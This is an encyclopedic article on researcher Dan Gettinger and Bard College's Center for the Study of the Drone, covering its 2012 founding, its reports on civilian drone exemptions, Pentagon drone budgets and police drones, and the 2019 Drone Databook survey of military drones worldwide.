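# Dan Gettinger and the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College

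## Bard College and the founding of the Center, 2012 to 2014

Dan Gettinger is an American researcher who studies military drones and the armed forces that fly them. In 2012, as an undergraduate at Bard College in Annandale-on-Hudson, New York, he and his classmate Arthur Holland Michel started the Center for the Study of the Drone, which they directed until it stopped work in spring 2020. Gettinger is known largely for compiling figures on military drones. His survey for the Center, *The Drone Databook* (2019), profiles 101 countries, and news outlets soon reported its totals. The Center's *Databook* page lists press coverage, starting with The Wall Street Journal. Aviation Week reported that 95 of the countries had military drones in active service, 58% more than a decade earlier, and the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics repeated the figures in *Study Shows More Countries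 Operating Military UAVs* (2019). A Naval Postgraduate School library guide still lists the survey as useful, though the Center no longer updates the survey.

Reporters had few sources for such figures. Stone (2017) wrote in *Meet the World's No. 1 Drone Expert*, a profile of Holland Michel for the news site OZY, that there was surprisingly little academic research on drones and that parties with a stake in the industry sponsored most of the white papers. Gettinger worked from a college and, according to a 2019 Bard College news item on the survey, used open-source data. Tim Kidwell, editor of the magazine Drone360, told Stone that the Center did the best job it could with the information available, but that much of this information was flawed and skewed everyone's data. Kidwell does not seem to have been hostile to the Center, since Gettinger wrote for Drone360, according to his biography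 on Robohub, a robotics website.

### The terms, and the debate of 2012

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board; Gettinger uses the two terms interchangeably in the Databook. An armed drone carries weapons. Specialists call it an unmanned combat aerial vehicle (UCAV) if it releases those weapons and returns to be used again. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported that at least 102 countries had military drones and around 40 had armed ones or were buying them (Callamard (2020), in *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*). Drones without weapons can still contribute to killing, which is the subject of Holland Michel's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020).

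A loitering munition is an expendable drone with a warhead. It circles in the air, sometimes for a long time, and explodes on impact. In the Center's *Loitering Munitions In Focus* (2017), a human "targeter" watches through the drone's cameras and decides when and what to strike. The scholarly report *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* emphasizes the machine's role more, defining the class as expendable aircraft that can use sensor-based analysis to detect targets and explode into them. The more of that work the machine does, the closer it comes to being a lethal autonomous weapon system, or what campaigners call a "killer robot", which can select and attack targets without further human input.

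Open-source research is research from public material, such as budgets, official statements, photographs, satellite images and social media.

In 2012 the American debate about drones was mostly about targeted killing, the premeditated use of lethal force against chosen people. The CIA was striking suspected militants in Pakistan and Yemen and would not acknowledge the operations. Advocates called drones more precise and more humane than the alternatives, while human rights activists raised concerns about civilian deaths, the psychological trauma of living under drones, and privacy. Boussios (2015), in *Changing The Rules of War*, judged the most contentious legal questions to be whether governments had the authority to carry out strikes and how international law defines a combatant.

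### Two seniors and a group of professors

Gettinger became interested in drones through reading Thucydides on the Peloponnesian War, in a sophomore seminar with Walter Russell Mead, a professor of foreign affairs and the humanities. He was struck by how weapon choices affected the city-states' strategies, according to *Military and Civilian Implications* (2014), an article that he and Holland Michel published in the Bardian, the college magazine. He earned his degree in political studies and wrote his Senior Project, or undergraduate thesis, on drones and the changing nature of modern warfare.

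Holland Michel, who studied history and writing, says the idea of a center was his. He had been following drones in the news and wanted an authoritative, unbiased source on them. "One day I had a flash of inspiration," he told Stone. He took the idea to Gettinger to get his opinion and found him already at work on his thesis. The two approached the college, which gave them an office and help with fundraising. The Bardian article gives the same sequence of events, and since Gettinger put his name to it, there is little reason to doubt Holland Michel's version. In fall 2012 the two men assembled a team of faculty members and helped design a course on drones, which drew an overwhelming response from students.

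Sources differ on who founded the Center. Bard College's *Student Initiatives* page names only Holland Michel and Gettinger, both class of 2013. A Bard press release of September 2014 adds six professors: Thomas Keenan, Gregory Moynahan, Roger Berkowitz, Maria Sachiko Cecire, Peter Rosenblum and Keith O'Hara. The Center's own About page gives Gettinger and Holland Michel the title "Founder" and lists Keenan as academic coordinator. Stone calls Holland Michel alone "the founder" and dates the Center to 2013, which is probably a mistake, since the college and the Center both give 2012. The lists of founders conflict less than they appear to, because the two students had the plan and recruited the professors, and the press release credits everyone who was there at the start.

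Holland Michel first thought of the Center as a short-term experiment because he did not know how long interest in drones would last. He told Stone that this changed after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, when researchers and journalists began asking him for data and quotations.

### What "interdisciplinary" meant

Students in Bard's drone courses worked across several disciplines. Keenan's seminar on drones, described in *HUM 245*, began with readings on harpies and demigods in Greek mythology, to explore an old fear of the sky. The class then compared the drone with earlier weapons, from the longbow to the hydrogen bomb, and discussed the ethics of surveillance before turning to drones in art, conservation and disaster relief. In fall 2013 O'Hara, a computer scientist, taught (De-)Coding the Drone, a course he had designed with Gettinger and Holland Michel. His students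 programmed unmanned systems and worked through a humanities reading list, with visiting speakers from philosophy, history, political science and the arts.

Undergraduates from the seminar also made a performance piece called "Drones." whose only overt reference to drones is its name. In *Performance Art*, a post about the video, the Center argued that the name was enough to make viewers connect every movement with targeted killing and aerial bombing.

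The Center addressed law and ethics through public events. That same fall, Bard students and cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point, with faculty from both institutions, debated the motion that drones do more good than harm. In September 2013, about a year after the Center began, it and Bard's Hannah Arendt Center held *Drones, Killer Robots and Push-Button Wars*, a discussion in New York between Berkowitz and Peter Asaro. Asaro, a media theorist and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, worked on targeted killing and on arms control for autonomous weapons. In *Phenomenology of Drones*, a post from October 2013, the Hannah Arendt Center regretted that concern for victims' rights had crowded out concern about what drones do to the societies that use them.

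The Center emailed a Weekly Roundup of drone news, commentary and art to people outside Bard. Keenan called it one of the most authoritative sources of drone news anywhere, though he was not a neutral judge, as he was one of the founding professors. In a podcast presented on Slate (Reuter and Syed, 2013, *Drone U Podcast*), Holland Michel and Gettinger argued that the public needed "drone literacy" and could not get it without some grounding in the history and ethics of the technology.

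In the Bardian article, they said the drone debate was inarticulate and misinformed because hardly anyone knew what a drone was. They wanted to inform the public without taking a side. Over time the Center described itself and its audience differently. An early statement, which the blog Geographical Imaginations reproduced in *Drones*, presents an "interdisciplinary research and art community". The 2014 press release describes a research, education and publication project that hopes to inform "the creation of policy". The later About page describes a research institution serving policy-makers and the public, and doesn't mention art. The teaching moved in a similar direction. When Gettinger, Keenan and Holland Michel taught a seminar together in 2016, they emphasized primary sources such as government reports and regulatory documents (Holland Michel, in *The Drone Revolutions*).

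### The Drone Primer

In September 2014, the Center released its first substantial publication, *The Drone Primer*, free of charge and for a general audience. Gettinger and Holland Michel wrote it with Alex Pasternack, Jason Koebler, Shawn Musgrave and Jared Rankin. About half of its sixteen short chapters deal with military matters and with culture, including a portfolio of drone art; the rest cover hobbyists, aviation rules, journalism, privacy and the government agencies that fly drones inside the United States. Gettinger, Holland Michel and their co-authors write in the introduction, "We have no political agenda," but acknowledge that each of them has opinions of his own.

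They begin by arguing that the word "drone" covers so many vehicles that technical features alone cannot define it. Most drones combine sensors, which gather information about the surroundings, with actuators, small mechanisms that move some part of the vehicle, such as a rudder. Drones differ in what links the sensors to the actuators. With a simple remote-controlled craft, a person watches the vehicle or its video and sends instructions. In most drones, a computer sits between the person and the actuators and may correct an instruction or block one that would cause a stall. Some drones operate without a person while they are moving, as when an aircraft finds its own way between points that someone set before take-off. The paper treats automation and autonomy as a gradient with no clear line between them.

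In the Bardian article, Gettinger and Holland Michel proposed defining a drone as any machine that senses its environment and uses actuators to move itself or change that environment. They wanted to include unmanned submarines and ground vehicles. Read literally, the definition also includes a factory robot picking parts off a belt. That breadth is harmless in a seminar but makes the definition unusable for a census, and Gettinger covered only aircraft in the Databook.

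Gettinger and his colleagues also outlined the legal dispute over targeted killing. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force, a text of about 60 words that let the president pursue the perpetrators and those who had helped or harbored them. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had no direct part in the attacks, so the Obama administration called it an "associated force", reasoning that a country at war with another is also at war with any country that joins its enemy. Critics replied that Pakistan and Yemen were not at war with the United States, and that strikes there without their consent violated the UN Charter. Gettinger and his colleagues did not take a side, but they noted that a leaked Justice Department paper defined an "imminent" threat so loosely that it required no clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future.

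They are less cautious about what drones can do. In the chapters on strategy and law, they make the disputed claim, without attributing it to anyone else, that drones help forces tell civilians from combatants. Data from Afghanistan are evidence against this. Callamard cited an analysis of classified data on American strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, in which drone strikes were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than conventional air attacks.

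The chapter on autonomy is more balanced. Armed forces had reason to want machines that act alone, because an enemy can attack the radio link between pilot and aircraft and a machine may decide faster than a person. The roboticist Ron Arkin argued that such machines could behave more ethically than soldiers because they would follow the rules of war. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted an international ban, arguing that machines cannot handle complex ethical situations. According to the chapter, no machine in 2014 was yet capable of fully autonomous decisions.

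The word "drone" was contentious. Critics of the technology used it, while manufacturers and enthusiasts preferred "UAV", and on Twitter the two groups held separate conversations. The authors chose "drone" and added a note explaining that they were not siding with the critics.

Chapter 4 of the Primer, on the spread of military drones, is the closest to Gettinger's later work. It separates large, long-endurance aircraft, which need satellite links and a rich state to pay for them, from small unarmed craft that stay up for a few hours at most. Most of the spread was in small drones, which were cheap and escaped international export restrictions. Micah Zenko and Sarah Kreps, two academics writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that because drones put no pilot at risk, governments will send them where they would once have held back. As an example of the danger, the Primer cites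 an incident in September 2013, when China flew a surveillance drone into Japanese airspace. Japan said it would shoot down such intruders, and a Chinese official answered that China would treat the downing of even an unmanned aircraft as an act of war.

The number of militaries with drones was harder to establish. The authors give a figure of 87 for 2013 and say it had probably grown, but they warn in the same chapter that estimates of the spread were probably overblown, particularly for countries that built their own aircraft. Ecuador, Nigeria, North Korea and others all claimed to have programs, but reliable details were scarce. Iran announced in 2014 that it had copied an American RQ-170 spy drone that came down on its territory, but the authors found no evidence that the copy worked. They print no source beside the figure of 87, and their key references are in reading lists on the Center's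 website. The figure also includes militaries that were "either developing or acquiring" drones but did not yet have them in service, so it cannot serve as a baseline for the 95 countries that Gettinger counted in 2019.

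## Reports and databases, 2014 to 2019

Gettinger explained the sources for the counts he published from 2015, which the Primer had not done. He used drone paperwork such as permits, incident reports and budget requests, and photographs where there was no paperwork. Holland Michel edited or co-wrote these studies.

### Civilian drones in American airspace

In 2014 it was illegal to fly a drone for business in the United States without special permission. Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration to write rules for commercial drones by September 30, 2015. Until then, Section 333 of a 2012 law let the agency exempt low-risk operators one at a time. The first six exemptions, in September 2014, went to companies that wanted to film movies and television. Gettinger described the early recipients in a spring 2015 post for the Center for the Study of the Drone, *The Drone Exemptions*.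 That July he and Holland Michel released a database, which they kept updating on the Center's website as *The Drone Exemptions Database*. The Verge, a technology news site, published a version with the first 500 companies (Price 2015, *New Database*).

Gettinger and Holland Michel wanted to know who planned to fly drones commercially, and for what. The FAA posted its exemption letters online, and the applicants' petitions were on a public docket. Every applicant had to name the drone and describe the work. The FAA sorted the work into only two classes, filming on closed sets and collecting data from the air, so Gettinger and Holland Michel created finer categories and assigned them by reading each description.

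*Analysis of U.S. Drone Exemptions 2014-2015* (Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2016) covered 2,732 exemptions. About three-quarters listed photography and film, real estate, or both. The Chinese company DJI made roughly two-thirds of the aircraft. Only 595 exemptions mentioned agriculture, although an industry association had forecast in 2013 that farming would be the largest market.

The database records intended uses, which are a poor guide to actual flights. An exemption covered only the uses in the petition, so applicants had good reason to list everything they might do. In the spring of 2015, 5.7% of new exemptions listed four or more kinds of work; in the last three months of the year, 21.2% did, often in text copied from another petition. About one in nine exemptions listed training, which the FAA did not yet allow exemption holders to offer. Gettinger and Holland Michel recognized this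 problem and looked separately at the 1,226 exemptions with a single purpose. Emergency services accounted for 2% of those, compared with 6.7% of all listed uses. Much of the apparent boom in emergency work during 2015 was therefore probably due to copied text.

Congress repealed Section 333 in 2018. The historical list on the FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* page has 5,541 entries, about twice as many as the 2016 analysis covered.

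The FAA received 10 reports from pilots of drones near their aircraft in May 2014 and 100 in May 2015. In *Drone Sightings and Close Encounters*, Gettinger and Holland Michel (2015) tried to work out how many of these incidents were dangerous. The FAA had released over 1,000 reports in two batches, the first after requests from news organizations and the second after an employee leaked several hundred to The Washington Post. Gettinger and Holland Michel removed duplicates and cases that didn't involve manned aircraft, such as drones near stadiums. They also corrected mistakes, including a report that placed an incident at Plovdiv in Bulgaria (code PDV) instead of Green Airport in Rhode Island (PVD). After adding a few records from other sources, they had 921 incidents between December 2013 and September 2015.

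They called an incident a close encounter if the drone came within 500 feet of a manned aircraft, or if the pilot declared a near midair collision, took evasive action, or used words like "almost hit". By this definition, 327 incidents, or 35.5% of the total, were close encounters. The other 594 were sightings, in which a drone was somewhere it should not have been but posed no clear threat of collision. Fortune (2015) called the study the first on the subject by researchers outside the aviation industry.

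The Academy of Model Aeronautics, the largest association of model-aircraft hobbyists, had already got a much lower figure, 3.5%, from the FAA's data by counting only reports that mentioned a near midair collision or an evasive maneuver. In March 2016 the FAA released 582 more reports, which Holland Michel and Gettinger examined in *Analysis of New Drone Incident Reports* (2016). The Academy of Model Aeronautics (2016) found evasive action in only 14 of them and attributed its disagreement with the Center to the lack of an objective standard.

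The association stood to benefit from a low number, but its point is fair. Of the 327 close encounters, 241 had a reported distance under 500 feet. The other 86 were classed as close encounters because of what the pilot did, declared or wrote. Even the distances are guesses by people passing a small object at high speed, and Gettinger and Holland Michel warned readers to treat them as approximate. The association's stricter test is also flawed, because a pilot may see the drone too late to turn. In June 2015, a pilot over Charlottesville, Virginia, reported that a drone came within 25 feet and left him no time to maneuver.

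### Adding up the defense budget

Gettinger told WAMC, a public radio station, that he began studying military spending because he could not find comprehensive, reliable figures on it. *Drones in the Defense Budget* (Gettinger 2017) put the Pentagon's drone request for fiscal year 2018 at $6.97 billion. The Pentagon's annual summary of major weapons gave $2.6 billion, but it covered only existing unmanned aircraft and left out some of their spare parts and everything still in development.

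To calculate his total, Gettinger went through the "justification books" in which the Pentagon explains its budget request to Congress. Each book divides a budget into numbered lines and describes what each line pays for. He used the procurement, research and construction books from the Air Force, the Army, the Navy and Marine Corps, and about 20 smaller bodies whose budgets the Pentagon groups together as "Defense Wide". He included a line if its description suggested that it was mostly or wholly about drones, but left out salaries and the cost of operating and maintaining the aircraft. His catalogue for 2013 to 2018 has more than 400 lines and projects, and half of the drone lines in the 2018 request were for $10 million or less.

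The largest item was the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed Air Force drone. A reader who looked up only the line for new aircraft and their ground equipment would find $388 million. Gettinger added:

- $321 million for modifications
- $201 million for research
- $174 million for spares and repairs
- $79 million from the budget of Special Operations Command
- $44 million for communications and other production charges
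- $26 million for construction at three bases

That makes about $1.23 billion, more than three times the first figure. He did the same for the other systems and then totaled the figures by department: $2,468 million for the Air Force, $2,368 million for the Navy and Marine Corps, $1,101 million for Defense Wide and $1,037 million for the Army.

Gettinger's $6.97 billion total includes $401 million for defenses against drones and $329 million for Hellfire missiles, which he counted in the Air Force subtotal but not in the Reaper's own budget. Both choices are defensible, but they affect his comparison with a 2013 Pentagon forecast of $3.7 billion in drone spending for 2018. He reported that the request was $3.3 billion higher than the forecast. Different definitions probably account for part of that gap.

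In other respects the total is too low, because the public budget books leave out some classified drone programs. For other programs, the books give the amount but not the details. Ghost Fleet, a secret project to make existing ships sail without crews and work together, was the largest drone research project in the Defense Wide request at $204 million. Gettinger had to rely on a public remark by William Roper, the head of the Pentagon office in charge, to describe what the money would buy.

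Ordinary research budgets cause a similar problem. The Navy's Defense Research Sciences project paid for some drone work, but the budget gave no separate amount for it, so Gettinger couldn't include it in his total. When a project like that matures and gets its own budget line, drone spending appears to jump even if the work is years old. Gettinger warned about this and said the Pentagon probably intended to spend more than his total, though public documents don't show how much more.

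He made three of these annual studies, but their headline totals are not directly comparable. In *Drone Spending in the Fiscal Year 2017 Defense Budget*, Gettinger (2016) first counted $3.954 billion for the Air Force, Navy and Army. Later that month, three more agencies published budget books that included a combined $503.3 million for drones, and he raised the total to $4.457 billion in an updated edition. In *Summary of Drone Spending in the FY 2019 Defense Budget Request*, Gettinger (2018) arrived at $9.39 billion. The published totals imply growth of 56% from 2017 to 2018 and 35% from 2018 to 2019, but Gettinger reported 21% and 26% because he recalculated the earlier year each time. By 2018, for example, he put the previous year's request at about $7.5 billion instead of $6.97 billion, partly because the Pentagon's new books listed past spending that the old ones had omitted.

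The 2019 request attracted the most press coverage, some of it inaccurate. A headline on Federal News Network's *Dan Gettinger* page gives the request as "$10M worth of drones", roughly a thousandth of the real amount. Gettinger counted 3,447 new air, ground and sea drones and called this a threefold increase on the 807 in the previous request. Marine Corps Times' *The Pentagon is asking for 3 times as many drones for 2019* (2018) reported this as three times as many, but 3,447 is more than four times 807. About 3,070 of the new drones were small aircraft that together cost $279 million, or 3% of the money.

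The Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, an industry group, independently arrived at $9.6 billion, close to Gettinger's total, according to C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon's latest budget is its largest counter-drone budget ever* (2018). This supports his estimate of the overall scale but gives less confidence in the details, since the association found $1.5 billion for defenses against drones and Gettinger found $1.05 billion. Congress eventually cut the drone budget by about $400 million. C4ISRNET's later article *After cuts, 2019 drone budget still largest ever for Pentagon* reported that it was still the largest the Center had tracked.

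### Photographs and local news

In *Drones Operating in Syria and Iraq*, Gettinger (2016) sought to establish which drones were in the conflict and who was flying them. Budget documents do not cover militias, so he used photographs and videos that people in or near the war zone had posted on Twitter and YouTube, many of which journalists and amateur weapons analysts had already collected. He identified 32 models from six countries: ten American, nine Chinese, six Iranian, four Russian, two Israeli and one Turkish. He could not identify another six types.

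Gettinger told models apart by their shape. Two Iranian reconnaissance drones, the Ababil-3 and the Mohajer-4, look much alike, but the Ababil has fixed wheels and a higher wing, while the Mohajer lands on skids. Ownership was harder to establish. He attributed several Iranian models to "Syrian government forces and/or Iran" and said it was not clear who was flying the Israeli Skylark.

Eight of the 32 models were hobby drones. The Islamic State flew a $116 foam aircraft called the Talon. Gettinger described the war as the first in which fighters had turned hobby drones into flying bombs. Iraq, by contrast, bought the Chinese CH-4, a large armed drone, in October 2015. The following January, an Iraqi CH-4 mistakenly killed nine members of an allied militia.

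Gettinger acknowledged that he had not independently verified the images. He had seen some of the drones only once or twice. The guide also gives a type that appeared in a single photograph the same weight as one that flew every day, because it counts models.

The Center's count of American police, fire and emergency departments with drones relied on local news, which Gettinger combined with FAA registrations and waivers and with local governments' minutes and contracts. The first edition, the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Public Safety Drones 2017* (2017), found at least 347 agencies. Gettinger's *Public Safety Drones* (2018) raised the number to 910, and Gettinger's *Public Safety Drones, 3rd Edition* (2020) raised it to 1,578.

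For the 2018 edition, Gettinger also used a list of agencies with FAA flight authorizations, which the news site MuckRock had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. He added 94 agencies from the list, confirming each with a second source. He contacted another 34 agencies to check that they had a drone.

Most of the agencies had never flown any aircraft before. Of the 910 agencies with drones in 2018, only 80 also flew manned aircraft. City police forces with drones had 272 employees on average, compared with 2,409 for those with helicopters or planes. Where Gettinger could find out how an agency got its drone, the most common source was a donation.

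Part of the increase between editions comes from better searching. The Daily Herald's *How U.S. police departments are using drones* (2017) cited the first edition's figure of at least 167 departments that acquired drones in 2016. A year later, Gettinger had found 258 for 2016. He therefore put growth during 2017 at 82%, much less than the jump from 347 to 910 suggests. He called the result "an estimate" rather than an official tally. It omits federal agencies, departments that borrow or hire drones, and any that do not disclose their drones.

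DJI and the Open Society Foundations helped pay for the 2020 edition, which found that 924 agencies flew DJI drones, while 46 flew those of the next most popular maker. Gettinger disclosed the funding and wrote that the Center kept sole control of the research. DJI had already led the 2018 count, with 523 of the 627 agencies whose drones he could identify.

### Loitering munitions and "killer robots"

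In 2017 Gettinger and Holland Michel published "Loitering Munitions", which surveyed these weapons in use or development and the possible benefits and dangers of their spread. On its summary page, the Center for the Study of the Drone traces the idea to the Kettering Bug, an early drone of the First World War meant to crash into its target with an explosive charge. The Israeli Harpy, from the early 1990s, was designed to attack radar stations and mobile missile launchers. By 2017 manufacturers were selling smaller versions to infantry units as a more precise alternative to mortars.

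Any count of loitering munitions has to classify them as drones or missiles, and Gettinger did this differently in different studies. His guide to Syria and Iraq includes the Switchblade, a small American loitering munition, among its 32 drone models, but his 2019 budget study lists an order for 1,618 Switchblades separately from the 3,447 new drones. Including them would have raised that total by almost half.

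In 2014 and 2015 Gettinger also wrote about lethal autonomous weapon systems for the Center's website. His post "What You Need to Know About 'Killer Robots'" opens with the two sides of the debate. Military strategists were planning for drones that could make targeting decisions without human input, while the United Nations was considering preemptive action. A second post, "Debating 'Killer Robots' at the United Nations", appeared on April 13, 2015, the day experts and delegates met in Geneva to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In these passages Gettinger reports what others planned and proposed, without arguing for or against a ban.

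The Center also published work by others on the UN talks about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), including Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler's *CNAS Primer on LAWS for UN Delegates* (2015). According to an unsigned summary in Robohub's *The Drone Center's Weekly Roundup* (2015), some states wanted a moratorium, while others hesitated to ban a technology that did not exist yet.

*Postgame* (2015), an account from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that over 90 states attended and that their views of what an autonomous weapon is diverged widely. Arms Control Today reported that the governments could agree only that the subject needed more study. The talks have continued under the same convention. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. There was still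 no treaty at the start of 2026.

Gettinger's own work on autonomy mostly tracked spending. He found $866 million in the 2019 budget request for research on autonomy, swarms and human-machine teams, up from $549 million in the 2017 budget. This included about $109 million for Project Maven, which used commercial artificial intelligence to identify objects in drone video. The true amount was higher because he counted only stand-alone projects, not autonomy research within other drone programs. He offered one technical judgment, that armed robots would have to navigate difficult terrain by themselves before they could serve alongside soldiers.

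### Work outside the Center

CNAS, the think tank behind the primer, lists a Drone Database among the products of its project on the spread of drones and credits the Center as its partner (CNAS 2017). In 2018–19 Gettinger was a fellow at the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. He also took part in the Forum on the Arms Trade, a network of specialists on weapons transfers, and the Drone Research Network.

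## The Drone Databook, 2019 and 2020

Until 2019, most of Gettinger's counts covered the United States or a single war. In *The Drone Databook*, which the Center for the Study of the Drone published on September 25, 2019, he tried to survey the drones of armed forces worldwide. He spent a year on it. Holland Michel edited the text, and the Open Society Foundations paid for part of the work.

### How Gettinger compiled it

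The Databook profiles 101 countries across seven regions. A full profile covers the drones a country has or plans to buy, the units that fly them and how those units train, and the country's drone bases, operations, research, and exports. Profiles are shorter where Gettinger found less information. The Databook also includes technical specifications for about three-quarters of the aircraft in service or development, and satellite images of 85 airports and test sites.

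Besides official records, images and social media, Gettinger used technical data, books, press reports and free databases of arms exports, such as that of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). He searched in several languages and published a glossary of local terms, since a search for "drone" would miss the "БПЛА" in a Russian document or the "İHA" in a Turkish one. Regional specialists advised him on how forces were organized and how to translate names.

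Gettinger left out ground and sea vehicles, most military drones from before the 1980s, and anything acquired by non-military agencies. For example, *Drone Databook Update* (Gettinger, 2020) reports that Turkey's military police and civilian police each received six Bayraktar TB2s, a Turkish armed drone. He counted only the military police's six in his total for the Turkish military.

Public sources often don't show whether a drone or a base is in active use. Gettinger wrote that he generally took a conservative approach and added notes where he was unsure. He called a base or test site "primary" only if drones had been there recently or over a sustained period. He listed airports that had hosted only one isolated series of test flights separately as "other" sites, along with some bases whose status was unclear. He was less cautious about deployments, treating any from the year before publication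 as current unless he had evidence to the contrary.

He sorted the aircraft by maximum take-off weight into three classes, which he took from NATO's guidance for training drone operators.

| Class | Take-off weight | Typical endurance | Typical payload | Types in service, 2019 | Countries operating them, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | under 150 kg | 1 to 3 hours | 5 kg | 107 | 85 |
| II | 150 to 600 kg | 10 hours | up to 70 kg | 36 | 44 |
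| III | over 600 kg | up to 24 hours or more | several hundred kg | 28 | 31 |

Weight is only a rough guide to a drone's purpose. Most Class I drones are unarmed and do reconnaissance, and some fit in a hand. But Gettinger also put loitering munitions, which explode on impact, in Class I, so a country that had only these would appear in the same column as one that had only reconnaissance drones.

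### What he found

Six of the 101 countries had only inactive drones or plans to buy some. The other 95 had active inventories, up 58% from roughly 60 countries in 2010.

Most of these countries, 63 in all, relied mostly or wholly on foreign-made drones, while 12 relied largely on their own. Forty-nine countries operated at least one type from the United States, 39 at least one from Israel and 32 at least one from China. Many bought from more than one of the three. These figures count each country once per supplier, regardless of how many of that supplier's drones it had.

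The Center for the Study of the Drone had not previously published anything comparable on the organizations that operate drones. Gettinger listed 269 drone units in 59 countries, including 217 that did little or nothing besides operate drones. He could date 173 of the units, and about two-thirds of those had begun flying drones, or had taken their current form, within the past decade. He also listed 236 bases and test sites in 61 countries. That list mostly shows where the larger drones were, because a soldier can launch a Class I drone by hand, without a runway or hangar.

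Gettinger believed that at least ten countries had carried out drone strikes: Azerbaijan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Nigeria, Pakistan, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 30 had drones capable of strikes or were acquiring them. He cautioned that armed forces used many of these aircraft mainly for surveillance or to find targets for manned planes.

### The total of 21,000 drones

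The number of aircraft is much less certain than the number of countries. Gettinger counted 21,000 confirmed drones in service and thought the real number was probably above 30,000. He had quantities for only about two-thirds of the systems in active inventories. He gave no quantities for several countries, including China and Iran, which both have large stocks.

He did not show how he arrived at 30,000. If the systems with no quantity listed were as numerous, on average, as the others, the total would be 31,500, close to his figure. But there is no reason to think they are, since that third of the systems includes every system China operates.

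The 21,000 may also include drones that countries no longer had or had not yet received, so it is not a strict minimum. Gettinger's tables give the approximate number of aircraft that each country acquired. The Australian army, for example, bought 18 Shadow reconnaissance drones, of which an estimated 15 remained, according to a note beside the figure. The same table lists six Tritons and 12 to 16 Reapers, large American drones that Australia did not expect to receive until 2022 or later. Gettinger does not say in his summary of findings whether the 21,000 includes aircraft like these. The total is probably still too low, because they would make little difference next to the missing Chinese and Iranian fleets, but "confirmed" suggests more certainty than the tables support.

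Confusion over units is another source of error. Manufacturers often sell drones in "systems" of several aircraft, so Gettinger put the number of systems in parentheses to distinguish it from the number of aircraft. Afghanistan's 16 ScanEagle systems, for example, contained 128 aircraft.

"At least" is more reliable for the number of countries, because one well-documented drone is enough to put a country on the list, and a secret program elsewhere can only raise the total. The growth rate could still be too high, because it also depends on the figure for 2010. If five of the 95 countries already had drones in 2010 and Gettinger didn't know it, the increase was 46% instead of 58%. He warned readers that his figures might not match those in the dozen or so earlier studies of drone proliferation, because scope and methods varied.

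A count of countries is also a poor measure of military strength, because Afghanistan and the United States each count as one. Afghanistan had a single model of reconnaissance drone, and American soldiers and contractors taught its crews to fly it. The United States had drones based in 13 countries. A count of aircraft can be misleading too. Gettinger gave quantities for 535 drones that Australia had already introduced, and 511 of them were tiny Black Hornet helicopters or Phantoms, a hobby model made by DJI.

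Training and adaptation also matter, but they are harder to put in a table. Gettinger told the news site Axios that South Korea understood small drones would become ubiquitous on the battlefield. Axios' *The military drone bonanza* drew on his profile to contrast the country's inventory, which was about what one would expect for its size, with its military's plan to train thousands of small-drone operators. The war in Ukraine has since provided stronger evidence. According to *UAVs* (2026), a dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, new technical and tactical responses to jamming often appear there within days. When software updates can no longer keep a small drone useful, its operators replace it with another model, so an inventory that is accurate when compiled may list few of the drones in use months later.

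### What reporters did with the figures

The Databook came out shortly after an attack on Saudi oil facilities that the United States blamed on Iran, and Gettinger mentioned the attack to The Wall Street Journal, according to Bard College. Axios reported that about half of the world's militaries were flying drones. Gettinger told Axios that the United States, China and Israel still had the most sophisticated operations, and that Turkey and Russia were emerging. He said China had less experience than the others but was probably learning from the countries that bought its drones.

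Most outlets reported the uncertain total carefully. The AIAA reported both the 21,000 and 30,000 figures, and Business Insider gave the lower one with a warning that the real number might be significantly higher. The Center's own press release, *Number of Countries with Military Drone Programs Swells to 95* (2019), was less careful. It gives the total as "likely at least 21,000" drones, which blurs the difference between what Gettinger had confirmed and what he estimated, and it omits the 30,000 figure.

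The trade publication Defense Daily summarized the 353-page survey at length but made one significant mistake. It presented the ten countries that Gettinger believed had already carried out drone strikes as the ones capable of doing so, when some of the other 30 were capable too.

### The March 2020 update

Six months later, Gettinger published an update with more than 100 additions, changes and corrections to the entries for nearly 50 countries. The number of countries with active programs rose from 95 to 102, drone types from 171 to 181, units from 269 to 280, and bases and test sites from 236 to 247. The number of countries with Class III drones rose from 31 to 35.

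Gettinger labeled his corrections. He had dated the arrival of two Philippine drones a year too early, assigned South Korea's Global Hawks to the wrong air force unit, and written that Spain's drone operations in Iraq ended in 2018, though they were still going on. None of these mistakes affected the main totals, but they show the kind of error found in open sources.

The update's inventory tables include seven countries that were missing from the Databook or had only inactive drones or plans in it: the Bahamas, Cyprus, Ghana, Guyana, Libya, Morocco and Niger. They probably account for the rise from 95 to 102. The evidence for them varies. For Morocco, Gettinger had press reports about three second-hand French drones, including one report with a headline questioning whether they had finally arrived, and a satellite image of one of the drones at a Moroccan air base. For Ghana, he had a YouTube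 video of a military parade and gave no quantity. For the Bahamas, he cited a report of a contract award in January 2020 and gave no year of introduction. If he counted the Bahamas as active on that basis, he was less cautious than usual.

The seven also show why the new total doesn't measure the pace of proliferation. Guyana's entry is for five small drones from a start-up company. Some newcomers, such as Libya, had their drones before Gettinger found out about them.

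### One entry, from source to table

On May 18, 2019, a ship delivered Turkish armored vehicles to Tripoli for the Government of National Accord (GNA), the UN-recognized side in Libya's civil war. It also unloaded two Ford trucks with elevating platforms. A UN panel of experts later concluded that the trucks were for the ground control stations of Bayraktar TB2 drones, whose crews use such platforms to raise their antennas. The defense publisher Janes (2019) reported that the panel also had cargo manifests showing that transport aircraft had carried parts and support equipment for at least three complete drones from Turkey to Misrata.

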